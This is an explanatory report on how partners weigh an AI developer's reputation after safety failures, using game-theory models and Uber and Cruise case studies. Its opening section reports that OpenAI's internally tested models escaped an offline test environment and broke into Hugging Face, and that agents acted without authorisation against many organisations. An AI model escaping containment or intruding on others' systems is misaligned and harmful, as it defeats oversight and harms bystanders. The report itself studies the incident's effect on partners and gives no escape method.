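# Reputation and partner choice among AI developers after safety failures

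## What a partner weighs after a safety failure

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on other organisations to supply chips and computing power, invest money and buy access to their models. A bad enough accident puts all of those relationships in question. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped an offline test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models, without direction from any employee (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). OpenAI's customers, suppliers and investors then had to decide whether to stay. Reputation affects such a decision, but price, convenience and a lack of alternatives can favour staying even when the developer's reputation has suffered.

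Reputation here means what others believe about an organisation's likely conduct, on the strength of its past conduct as they know it. A safety failure is an event in which an AI system, or the organisation running or supplying it, causes or nearly causes harm that its safeguards should have prevented. A partner is any organisation with a continuing tie to a developer: a customer, supplier, cloud or chip provider, investor, evaluator, government or co-developer. Partner choice is the decision to begin, keep, limit or end such a tie when alternatives exist. (A customer with only one possible supplier has a problem, but no choice of partner.)

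A bystander is someone harmed by a failure who has no contract with the organisation that caused it. A single failure can harm many bystanders. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, OpenAI told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them without an OpenAI contract had no business relationship to end in response.

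On this definition reputation is a belief, which can change while behaviour stays the same. Fombrun, Gardberg and Barnett use a different notion, "reputational capital", which rises when customers, employees and investors support a company and falls when they withdraw that support. The two can differ, because a customer may think much worse of a developer after an accident and still renew the contract. Different partners may also react quite differently to the same news, so Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) start *Hacking corporate reputations*, which uses data breaches as its main test case, by asking which stakeholders react at all.

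### What each partner stands to lose

A customer that has built its software around one developer's model must adapt and retest that software to switch to another, and the new model may do the job less well. An investor can try to sell, but at a price that already reflects the bad news. An evaluator, meaning an outside body that tests models for dangerous behaviour, loses access to the model if it leaves, along with the chance to catch the next fault.

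A cloud provider that leaves a developer mainly loses revenue, which can be very large. Microsoft took in $10bn from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the end of that quarter, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2bn for earlier business, and Microsoft held 24% of OpenAI. A step that hurt OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft as a supplier, creditor and part-owner. Leaving might not even deprive OpenAI of computing power for long, since an April 2026 agreement allows it to use other cloud providers.

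Government agencies lose a tool when they drop a developer, but they also have a power that private partners lack. In *Does Conviction Matter?*, a chapter on American companies that settle criminal charges, Alexander and Arlen (2018) discuss agencies that exclude a firm from federal contracts, or revoke its licence, when the settlement reveals a higher risk of future harm to the agency's own interests. An agency that does this is protecting itself, much as a nervous private customer would.

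### Four responses

A partner can leave, carry on as before, or pause by stopping new work or switching off access while it finds out what happened. It can also stay on stricter terms, such as tighter limits on what an AI agent may access or change, a right to inspect the logs, a lower price, or more liability for the developer.

Tjemkes and Furrer divided the options more finely in an experiment that used scenarios of business alliances in trouble. They distinguished seven responses: exit, opportunism, three kinds of "voice" (aggressive, creative and considerate), patience and neglect. Exit is leaving, and patience is close to staying unchanged. Voice means that managers press the other side to put things right, which is presumably how most stricter terms come about. Opportunism and neglect are harder to measure from outside because one side exploits the relationship or puts less into it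 while the contract stands, so a count of cancelled contracts would miss both.

Pausing has no obvious place among the seven, but it does happen. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, found that criminal allegations against public corporations often come with reports of customers ending or suspending their relationships. After an AI failure, customers have another reason to pause, because the facts may take a long time to emerge and a customer who decides sooner has to guess at part of what happened. Mint, for example, reported that OpenAI faced a months-long review of around 50 petabytes of data.

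Stricter terms are available mainly to partners with bargaining power. Alexander and Arlen expect customers and suppliers who learn something bad about a firm to pay it less or charge it more, if they have enough market power to do so. A large bank can probably renegotiate its contract with an AI developer, while a ten-person company that buys access by credit card has to take the standard terms or go elsewhere.

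### Three reasons for leaving

Managers may end a partnership after a safety failure because they fear that the next failure will harm their own organisation, because they fear being seen with the offender, or because they think that what the offender did was wrong and want no part of it. They cancel the contract in each case, and their public statement may well appeal to principle whatever their actual reason.

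*Run Away or Stick Together?*, a theoretical paper by Bruyaka, Philippe and Castañer on why companies abandon allies in trouble, separates two of these concerns. "Relational uncertainty" is a partner's doubt about whether the troubled firm is still trustworthy and committed. "Stigma anxiety" is the fear of sharing its disgrace. Relational uncertainty is somewhat broader than fear of another failure, because it includes the concern that a firm busy with repairs has less time and money for joint work. For example, an AI developer that moves its best engineers onto an investigation may deliver late to its customers even if nothing goes wrong again. The paper doesn't treat moral disapproval as a separate concern. The closest it comes is the animosity partners feel when they learn of avoidable misconduct, which it counts as another source of relational uncertainty.

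LEGO's break with Shell is a clear case of fear of association. In 2014 Greenpeace, which opposed Shell's plans to drill for oil in the Arctic, aimed its campaign at LEGO, Shell's partner since the 1960s. It released a video of an Arctic made of LEGO bricks and covered in oil, which drew nearly 6 million views in a few days. LEGO at first defended the relationship as good for the world, then announced that it would not renew the £68m partnership. LEGO had no part in the drilling, and a spill would not have damaged its toys. Disapproval of Shell doesn't explain much either, since LEGO had initially defended the relationship.

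The collapse of Arthur Andersen is harder to interpret. Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that failed in 2001, and its other clients had to decide whether to keep an auditor that investors no longer trusted. The University of Michigan's *Client defections* summarises a study by Michael Jensen, a professor of strategy there, who followed about 900 publicly traded clients from 15 October 2001 until the end of August 2002, when the last of them had dismissed Andersen. Clients with strong institutional investors and more analysts following them tended to leave early. Clients that paid higher audit fees, which Jensen takes as a sign of commitment to quality, were also more likely to leave. He concludes that many clients left to protect their own reputations, not only because they were uncertain about Andersen's work.

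The pattern with investors and analysts fits that reading well. The audit fees fit it less clearly, because a company that pays extra for a careful audit also has more reason to worry about a careless one. Fear of harm and fear of association probably both influenced many of these firms, and the two are hard to separate with an auditor, because companies hire auditors to give other people confidence in their accounts.

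### A decision rule

The following rule is an illustration only, with no claim to be a finding from the research. A partner leaves when

**p × L + S > K + G**

Here p is the chance of another failure that affects the partner, and L is the partner's loss if that happens. S is the damage to the partner's own standing if it stays. K is the switching cost, meaning the money, time and performance the partner loses in replacing the organisation it leaves. G is the value it gives up by using the next best alternative. To be comparable, all five should cover the same period, such as the time left on a contract.

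Suppose that p is 5%, L is $100m and S is $2m. The expected cost of staying is then $5m plus $2m, or $7m. If the next best supplier is just as good, so that G is zero, the partner leaves a supplier that costs $3m to replace and keeps one that costs $40m to replace, even if it thinks equally badly of both. The table adds two variations on the $3m replacement, again with invented figures in millions of dollars.

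| Situation | p × L | S | K | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier is cheap to replace | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Leaves (7 against 3) |
| Supplier is expensive to replace | 5 | 2 | 40 | 0 | Stays (7 against 40) |
| Cheap to replace, but the alternative is just as likely to fail | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Stays (7 against 8) |
| The same, after other customers have left in public | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Leaves (10 against 8) |

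If switching cost $40m, the partner would leave only if p rose above 38%, but at $3m the threshold falls to 1%. A small change in reputation can therefore decide whether a customer with low switching costs leaves, while one with high switching costs may stay even after the developer's reputation collapses.

In the third row, the alternative supplier has its own 5% chance of a $100m loss, which adds $5m to G. The decision to switch depends on how much riskier the developer that had the failure looks than the firm that would replace it. If customers come to believe every developer has the same weakness, they gain little by switching.

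That third partner would do even better by bargaining. If limits on the AI agent halved p and cost $1m in lost usefulness, staying would cost $5.5m, compared with $7m for staying unchanged and $8m for leaving. Stricter terms would also save the locked-in partner $1.5m, but it would find them harder to get because the developer can probably work out that the partner has nowhere else to go.

The last row follows Jensen's account of Andersen, in which defections by large clients and media coverage of earlier defections led to more defections. Under the rule, each public exit raises S for those who remain. According to the University of Michigan, Jensen advises a firm in Andersen's position to privately persuade its most important clients to stay, then have them announce that they are staying.

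Some facts about a failure move p and S in opposite directions. Drawing on earlier research, Bruyaka and colleagues write that disgrace is more likely the more severe the event was, the more it stood out, and the more the firm could have controlled it. Observers tend to pity a firm for an accident beyond its control and blame it for one it could have prevented. If an AI developer's engineers could not have foreseen what a model would do, the company may escape some of the blame, but its customers have more reason to expect a repeat. If somebody ignored a known procedure, the company gets more blame, but the problem is easier to fix. Alexander and Arlen list the usual repairs after corporate crime, such as dismissing the managers responsible, spending more on compliance and hiring an outside monitor. They argue that a firm can come out of a settlement less likely to offend than before. A partner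 who finds the repairs convincing should lower p.

Real managers will not follow the rule exactly. *Status quo bias and poaching avoidance in selecting strategic alliance partners* (2025) reports laboratory experiments in which participants whose firm already had a partner tended to include that partner in their offers. They formed the best available alliance less often than participants who started without a partner. Participants running unattached firms also held back from luring attractive companies out of existing alliances. Both habits favour staying, since managers prefer the partner they have and a better one may never approach them. A board facing a real intrusion would presumably look harder at the alternatives than participants in a laboratory game, but the bias is still a reason to expect fewer departures than the calculation alone would suggest.

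### Where bystanders come in

L includes only the partner's own losses. Suppose a failure costs bystanders $500m and costs the developer's customers nothing. The rule leaves out the bystanders' losses, which can affect a customer's decision in only two ways. They may indicate a higher p, since an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computers might do the same to a client's. Or they may raise S, because people start asking the customer why it still works with the developer.

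Neither route depends much on how badly the bystanders suffered. If the failure raises the customer's estimate of p from 5% to 6%, the cost of staying rises by $1m, whether the bystanders lost $500m or $5m. Alexander and Arlen similarly argue that the reputational cost of settling a corporate crime case depends on whether the crime harmed those who deal with the firm and whether the facts reveal a heightened risk of more misconduct, not on the opinion of the world at large. By contrast, conduct towards third parties counts directly in indirect reciprocity, where cooperation is sustained because people help those known to have helped others.

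A customer whose managers disapprove on moral grounds is the exception to the rule. It would leave over the $500m even if p and S were both zero, and would accept K and G without any return that the rule includes. One could add a term for conscience, but outsiders would find its value very hard to establish because they could easily mistake the other two motives for conscience.

Usually, then, somebody has to make harm to bystanders a problem for the partner, as Greenpeace did with LEGO. Publicity seems to matter a good deal. Bruyaka, Zaynutdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Stick together or break apart?*, studied 40 publicly traded American airlines from 1985 to 2016 and found that a stigmatising event was not enough by itself to break up an alliance. Negative media coverage had more influence than the characteristics of the event. High-status airlines drew harsher coverage, but their status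 also weakened the event's effect on whether their partners left. Airlines are an imperfect guide to AI developers, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while an intrusion by a software agent can go unnoticed for days. If the finding carries over, bystanders harmed by an intrusion that stays out of the news can expect little help from the developer's partners.

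## Models in which reputation sustains cooperation

Bystanders would have more protection if an AI developer that harmed strangers lost business with everyone who heard about it. Biologists and game theorists have studied for decades when reputation can sustain cooperation in a group, and some have recently applied the same mathematics to AI developers, their users, the media and regulators. Their results come from equations and computer simulations with invented numbers, so they show what could happen under stated conditions, not what companies have done.

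### Helping those who have helped others

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled a population in which players meet in random pairs. One player, the donor, can help the other, the recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. The two will probably never meet again, so the donor can't count on the recipient to return the favour, but helping improves the donor's image score. Every player's score starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a number, k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k.

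In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mix of strategies, and the computer drew 125 pairs in each generation. Helping took 0.1 points from the helper and gave the recipient 1 point. Players who collected more points left more offspring with the same strategy. After 166 generations, every player had the strategy k = 0, which means helping newcomers and anyone else whose reputation score was not negative. Players averaged only 2.5 encounters per generation, so cooperation didn't require them to know each other for long.

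It did need information. If q is the probability that a player knows the other's score, cooperation requires

**q > c/b**

The condition follows from comparing payoffs. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient is a defector, meaning a player who never helps. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a cooperator loses c and gains b. A defector loses nothing, but gains b only if the donor doesn't know its record, which has probability 1 − q. Cooperating yields more when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

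For example, suppose help costs the donor $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient. Then q, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, must exceed 20% for cooperation to last. If donors know the record half the time, a cooperator nets $8 and a defector $5. If they know it only 10% of the time, the cooperator still nets $8 but the defector gets $9. The more help costs relative to its value, the more often donors must know the recipient's record.

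Meeting the condition doesn't make cooperation permanent. When Nowak and Sigmund let a few offspring switch to a random strategy, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Players who checked records drove out the defectors. With few defectors left, players who helped everybody did as well as those who checked, and they spread by chance. Defectors then returned to exploit them.

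### How observers judge a refusal

Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known defector loses a point, just as it would for refusing a player with a perfect record. Punishing defectors therefore damages the punisher's own reputation, while helping them lets defection spread. Under an alternative rule called standing, players lose their good standing if they refuse to help a recipient in good standing, but they may refuse one in bad standing without penalty.

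*A tale of two defectors* shows that when players make mistakes, image scoring can no longer support indirect reciprocity, while standing remains stable. Under image scoring, an accidental refusal lowers a player's score, so the next donor refuses that player and loses a point too, and refusals can spread through the group. Standing stops this chain, but it requires observers to know the recipient's record as well as the donor's action.

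The same problem could arise in business. If a cloud provider cuts off an AI developer after an intrusion, customers who know about the intrusion may approve, but those who hear only about the cancelled contract may conclude that the provider is unreliable. A provider that expects its customers to hear only about the cancellation therefore has a reason to keep the contract, whatever it thinks of the developer.

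Theorists have since identified eight judging rules, the "leading eight", under which almost everyone cooperates if the whole population adopts the same rule, as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains. Standard models assume that everyone uses one rule, but *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that people in experiments use different rules. AI companies' partners surely do too, since an investor and a government agency may disagree about whether the same accident was excusable.

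The evidence that real people behave as the models predict is also thin. *Helping in humans and other animals* finds mixed results on whether people use the stable judging rules, and little real-world evidence for indirect reciprocity. It criticises one prominent field study for showing only that people care about their reputations. To demonstrate indirect reciprocity, researchers would also have to show that third parties voluntarily reward people with good reputations. Similarly, when an AI developer spends heavily on its image after an accident, this shows that its managers expect reputation to matter, but customers leaving would be stronger evidence that it does.

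### When players choose their partners

Companies compare suppliers and pick one, rather than meeting at random. This makes their situation closer to what the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called a biological market, where individuals can compare partners and leave a poor one for a better one.

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, added partner choice to image scoring. In earlier models, each donor was assigned a recipient and decided only whether to help. Roberts let donors give to anyone in their group, or to nobody. Random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection, while free choice produced almost maximal cooperation, because help went very reliably to those who gave it. Donors can punish a defector by helping somebody else instead, which doesn't hurt their own scores.

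In the mathematical model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025), players with an alternative partner available gave more help that others could see and less help that nobody would notice. Unnoticed help fell because players have less reason to care whether a partner does well if that partner is easy to replace. Partner choice had a better overall effect when relationships were short, when observers judged players by the help they saw, and when a player could have several good partners at once.

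If the result carries over to AI, competition for customers would push developers towards safety work that buyers can see, such as published test results, but might do little to encourage careful internal logging that buyers never inspect. Customers could also neglect the relationship, since one that can switch developers next month has little reason to spend a week helping the current one trace an obscure fault. AI contracts only partly meet Barclay's favourable conditions, since many customers can use several models at once but may stay with each for a long time.

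### Can the media keep AI developers safe?

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a model with no government regulation. They were partly inspired by cases where publicity had changed companies' behaviour. In 2024, for instance, Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses.

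The model has two populations, users and developers. In each round, one user meets one developer. The developer has either paid extra to make its product safe or left it unsafe to save money, and the user either adopts the product or doesn't. A developer earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product. The user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one.

Users can't see whether a product is safe, and they follow one of four strategies. Some always adopt and some never do. Others follow a free but lazy media outlet whose recommendations are no better than a coin toss. The rest pay for a good outlet, which investigates developers and identifies them correctly with a fixed probability. The outlets only supply information, so bad coverage hurts a developer only through lost sales.

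The table gives average payoffs for one set of the paper's parameter values, in which the good outlet is right 90% of the time and costs its readers 0.05, and safety costs the developer 0.1.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
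| Follows lazy outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follows good outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A developer earns more by developing safely only when it meets a user who follows the good outlet, in which case it earns 0.26 instead of 0.04. With any other user, it earns 0.1 more by skipping safety. On these figures, safe development is more profitable once about 31% of users follow the good outlet.

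With the same payoffs, however, users do best by paying to follow the good outlet only when between roughly 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to avoid AI altogether. When more developers are safe, unsafe products are so rare that users do better to adopt everything and avoid the subscription fee.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modelled how behaviour changes over time by letting strategies spread when they earned more than average, as if players copied their more successful peers. When the strategies started in an even mix, the good outlet gained readers and developers became safer. Users then stopped paying for information, unsafe developers took advantage of them, and the good outlet became worth reading again. Safe products and wide adoption could persist for a long time in these cycles, but universal safety was never stable under realistic costs.

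Cooperation broke down if either cost was too high. The limit was about 0.25 for the cost of safety and about 0.35 for the cost of good information, when the good outlet was right 90% of the time and the other cost was held at 0.1. A developer earns only 0.4 from each adoption, so cooperation could survive with safety taking up to about five-eighths of that. At higher costs, cooperation also required more accurate reporting.

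The outcome also depended on the starting mix. In one comparison with a safety cost of 0.2, a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed until no developer was safe and no user adopted. Of 1,172,286 starting mixes, 38.6% ended in this collapse. The cooperation rate, which combines the share of safe developers with the share of encounters in which users adopt, averaged 0.54 across all starting mixes.

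A small population can recover from the collapse if players occasionally try something new. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, groups that started with no safe developers and no adoption consistently reached high levels of cooperation. An industry with a bad record might recover in the same way if a few developers invested in safety before it was profitable and a few users made the effort to identify them.

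The model leaves out rival products and harm to bystanders, which are both part of partner choice as companies face it. A user who rejects one developer has no other product to buy and gets nothing. Harm falls only on the person using the product, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, so an AI agent that served its customer perfectly but broke into a stranger's computers would count as safe. They also note that users refuse unsafe products out of self-interest and do not aim to reward good behaviour, which means that under the decision rule above, users weigh only their own expected loss.

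### Trusting, checking and relying on a regulator

In the media model, users buy information from somebody else. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) has them do their own checking and defines trust as checking less often. The same user and developer interact for ten rounds. Each round, the user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 from adoption and gives up 0.5 if it makes the product safe. If the product is unsafe, the developer instead pays an outside penalty, such as a fine.

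Some users always adopt and some never do. Tit-for-tat users adopt at first, check every time, and continue only if the previous round was safe. Two other groups start the same way but check only a quarter of the time after three consistent results. One comes to trust the developer after three safe rounds. The other stops adopting after three unsafe rounds but still checks in case the developer improves.

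Losing future sales can hurt an unsafe developer far more than a fine. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. A tit-for-tat user buys the unsafe product only once, so the developer averages 0.39 per round over ten rounds.

Bashir and colleagues found three main long-run outcomes: users abandon unsafe AI, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or developers provide safe AI that users widely adopt. Unsafe AI remains popular when it still gives users some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Safe AI that users adopt unconditionally is stable only when the penalty exceeds that cost.

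In one set of numerical runs, where the penalty was 0.1 and safety cost 0.5, all developers became safe when checking cost little, despite the weak penalty. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them and adoption collapsed. Simulated users who learned from their own experience, instead of copying others, sustained safe development at somewhat higher checking costs, because some of them were always checking the developers.

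An earlier model, in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), tracks the reputation of the regulator instead of the developer. Regulators, which may be public bodies or private audit firms, decide whether to spend money on enforcement. In the basic version they always do better by not enforcing, because users can't tell a diligent regulator from a careless one. In another version, users can see regulators' reputations and adopt AI only where the regulator has a good one.

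This worked when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 and failed when it cost 5. The regulator earns 4 when users adopt, so protecting its reputation is worthwhile only at the lower cost, unless somebody else pays for enforcement. The same logic would apply to the outside evaluators who test AI models. If thorough testing costs more than a good reputation earns, an evaluator has a reason to do less of it, and customers who rely on its reports will learn little about the developer.

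Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the mathematical players in this game with language models told to act as user, developer and regulator. Making trust depend on the regulator's reputation often led to worse behaviour. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o were more optimistic than those on Mistral Large. The experiment is weak evidence of how companies behave, but it suggests that the benefit of conditional trust depends on players responding to payoffs as the equations assume.

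### Testing the assumptions against the AI industry

The models differ in detail, but the hopeful results rely on some combination of five assumptions:

- players have many interchangeable partners;
- they have repeated encounters, with the same partner or with others who know their record;
- reliable records of past conduct are public;
- players keep the same identity over time;
- punishing a bad partner costs the punisher little.

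The models treat partners as interchangeable, with 100 players in the 1998 simulation and 50 developers in the media simulation. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a customer who rejects one has few alternatives, and those may share the same weakness. The mathematics of strategies spreading by imitation also suits a large population better than a few firms whose managers plan around one another's next move. However, journalists and customers can follow a handful of developers more closely than fifty. Alalawi and colleagues list the choice of AI system among the features that future models should add, and Bashir and colleagues call for models with several competing developers.

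These models assume repeated encounters, which fits AI fairly well because customers use the same model daily and renew their contracts. But routine use may reveal very little about serious risks. In the trust-or-check model, a single check tells the user whether the developer is safe. If an unsafe system instead causes visible harm once in a thousand uses, a customer who checks ten uses has only about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. Customers therefore depend on records of what happened to other people.

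Existing public databases link only some AI incidents to a developer. In undated figures from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. Such incidents can't affect any particular developer's reputation, though they may affect that of AI in general. The figure probably exaggerates the problem for major failures at well-known developers, since a small fraud committed with an unidentified image generator is much harder to trace than a large intrusion that investigators examine for months.

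Even when a record names the developer, the number of entries is a poor guide to that developer's conduct. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, incidents associated with OpenAI rose dramatically in 2023, after the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A product with many more users will produce more incidents even if each use is as safe as before. To compare developers fairly, a customer would need to know how much people used each system and how serious the incidents were.

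*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the main public databases of AI incidents as voluntary and crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the operators filter and publish them. The databases lack support from industry and government, and often don't have the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society, so the companies with the best information are not its main source.

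Other industries have better incident reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that official systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, with most reports coming through one central system and at least ten others adding to it. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined had reporting systems beyond independent databases. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, and the EU's rules were not yet in operation. New York has since passed its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. However, a mandatory report filed confidentially with a regulator would not help potential partners, such as customers comparing suppliers, because they could not read it.

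A variation on the media model gives a rough idea of how much these gaps matter. Suppose that public records never list a safe developer as unsafe but miss some unsafe ones, and that every user follows the records. If safety costs 0.1 and each adoption is worth 0.4, safety is the better choice only if an unsafe developer has more than a 25% chance of being exposed, which is the condition q > c/b in another form. If half of all failures reached the public record and half of those entries named the developer, that chance would be exactly 25%, and safety would bring no advantage. These numbers are invented to illustrate how two ordinary gaps can together remove the incentive to be safe.

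Late disclosure weakens the incentive in another way. In the models, players can act on a partner's record at their next encounter, but the facts of a real AI failure can take months to establish. In the meantime, customers renew contracts and investors provide money. When several laboratories must report related problems but do so at different times, as four did in a case discussed later, the first to disclose may also look worse than those that have not yet done so. Under image scoring, partners would then punish candour. To reward it, they would have to judge disclosure separately from the failure itself.

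In these models, a player keeps its record for as long as it plays, but a company can change its managers, owners or name.

In these models, punishing a partner requires little or no sacrifice. In Nowak and Sigmund's game, a donor who refuses to help keeps c, the amount that helping would have taken, but may lose a reputation point. In Roberts's version, the donor picks somebody else. A company that leaves its AI developer, however, has to bear the switching costs, and a supplier such as Microsoft would lose a very large customer. These losses fall on the partner that leaves, while everybody shares the benefit of a more careful industry, so each partner would prefer that another one did the punishing.

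This last difficulty may be smaller for partners with bargaining power than it is in the models, because the models allow only adoption or refusal. A customer that can insist on stricter terms may gain on balance by punishing the developer that way while remaining a customer.

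## Uber and Cruise after their self-driving crashes

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Both companies have since stopped developing robotaxis. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to regulators. The evidence is weaker than it looks for the common view that this omission hurt the company more than the crash did.

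### Uber and the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car, a modified Volvo, hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to apply emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to step in, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the collision.

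The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Documents the investigators released indicated that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers (Fortune, 2019).

The table lists the main decisions that followed.

| Who decided | Date | Decision | Stated reason | Other plausible reasons |
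|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 26 March 2018 | Suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state | Public safety | Criticism of the state's own light regulation |
| Nvidia, which supplied Uber with computing hardware | 27 March 2018 | Paused its own tests on public roads | To learn from the crash | Fear of a second accident during hostile coverage |
| Toyota, already an investor in Uber | 20 March 2018 | Paused its own tests on American public roads | Possible emotional effect on its test drivers | The same fear |
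| Toyota | 27 August 2018 | Invested $500m in Uber and agreed to fit Uber's system to its minivans | To develop self-driving ride services | A larger stake in ride-hailing, and a buyer for its cars |
| Uber, as owner of the self-driving unit | 7 December 2020 | Sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving company, and invested $400m in Aurora | To bring self-driving cars to its app through Aurora | High costs, slow progress and pandemic losses |

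Arizona was the only one of the three partners to restrict Uber. The state had welcomed Uber's tests, and the NTSB later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors in the crash, so the governor had his own reputation to protect. Uber had closed its Arizona test programme by late May, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018).

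Nvidia and Toyota stopped testing their own self-driving cars but kept their ties with Uber. They apparently took the crash as a warning about a technology they were developing too. Toyota then increased its investment in Uber without waiting for the NTSB's final report on the cause, which the agency adopted almost fifteen months later. The two companies planned to have Toyota's own safety system monitor the road independently of Uber's software, which is close to continuing the partnership on stricter terms. Toyota was also buying into a ride-hailing business with millions of customers, so the investment is weak evidence that it trusted Uber's engineers.

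Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora nearly three years after the crash. Uber was losing money, the pandemic had reduced demand for rides, and self-driving research was far from earning anything. The crash had delayed the work, but Uber might have sold the unit even without it.

Uber then became a partner for other self-driving companies. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had once sued Uber over stolen trade secrets, but it began offering rides through Uber's app in Phoenix in 2023 and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. In July 2025 Uber agreed with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro to put at least 20,000 robotaxis on its app over six years, with the first launch planned for 2026. Uber's record as a developer probably mattered little to these companies, since they would supply the software and Uber would supply the passengers.

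### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at a San Francisco junction, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

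Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what employees had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. The report is limited because the lawyers were working for the companies under investigation and did not interview the regulators.

More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact and left out the Nissan. The video they showed journalists stopped just before the Cruise car reached the woman. They kept showing it into the afternoon, hours after they had a full 45-second recording.

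Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full recording and answer any questions. In three meetings, including those with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In a fourth meeting, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly, and officials saw the dragging and asked about it.

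The California DMV and Cruise still disagree about what Cruise showed at their meeting. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement from another government agency. A forensic review for Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown. The law firm concluded that employees had tried to play the full version and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

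Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's written report to NHTSA. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The report, filed the day after the crash, had to describe what happened before, during and after the collision, but it omitted the dragging. A second report, filed ten days after the crash, also omitted it, although Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October. An employee could send the complete video and still file a misleading report, so the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, but Cruise's admission makes it hard to blame the whole affair on a poor internet connection.

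### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October 2023. Cruise could still test in California with a human behind the wheel. Three days later it told NHTSA it was pausing driverless operations everywhere, and then recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. In December it cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings also left.

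Three authorities fined Cruise over its reporting:

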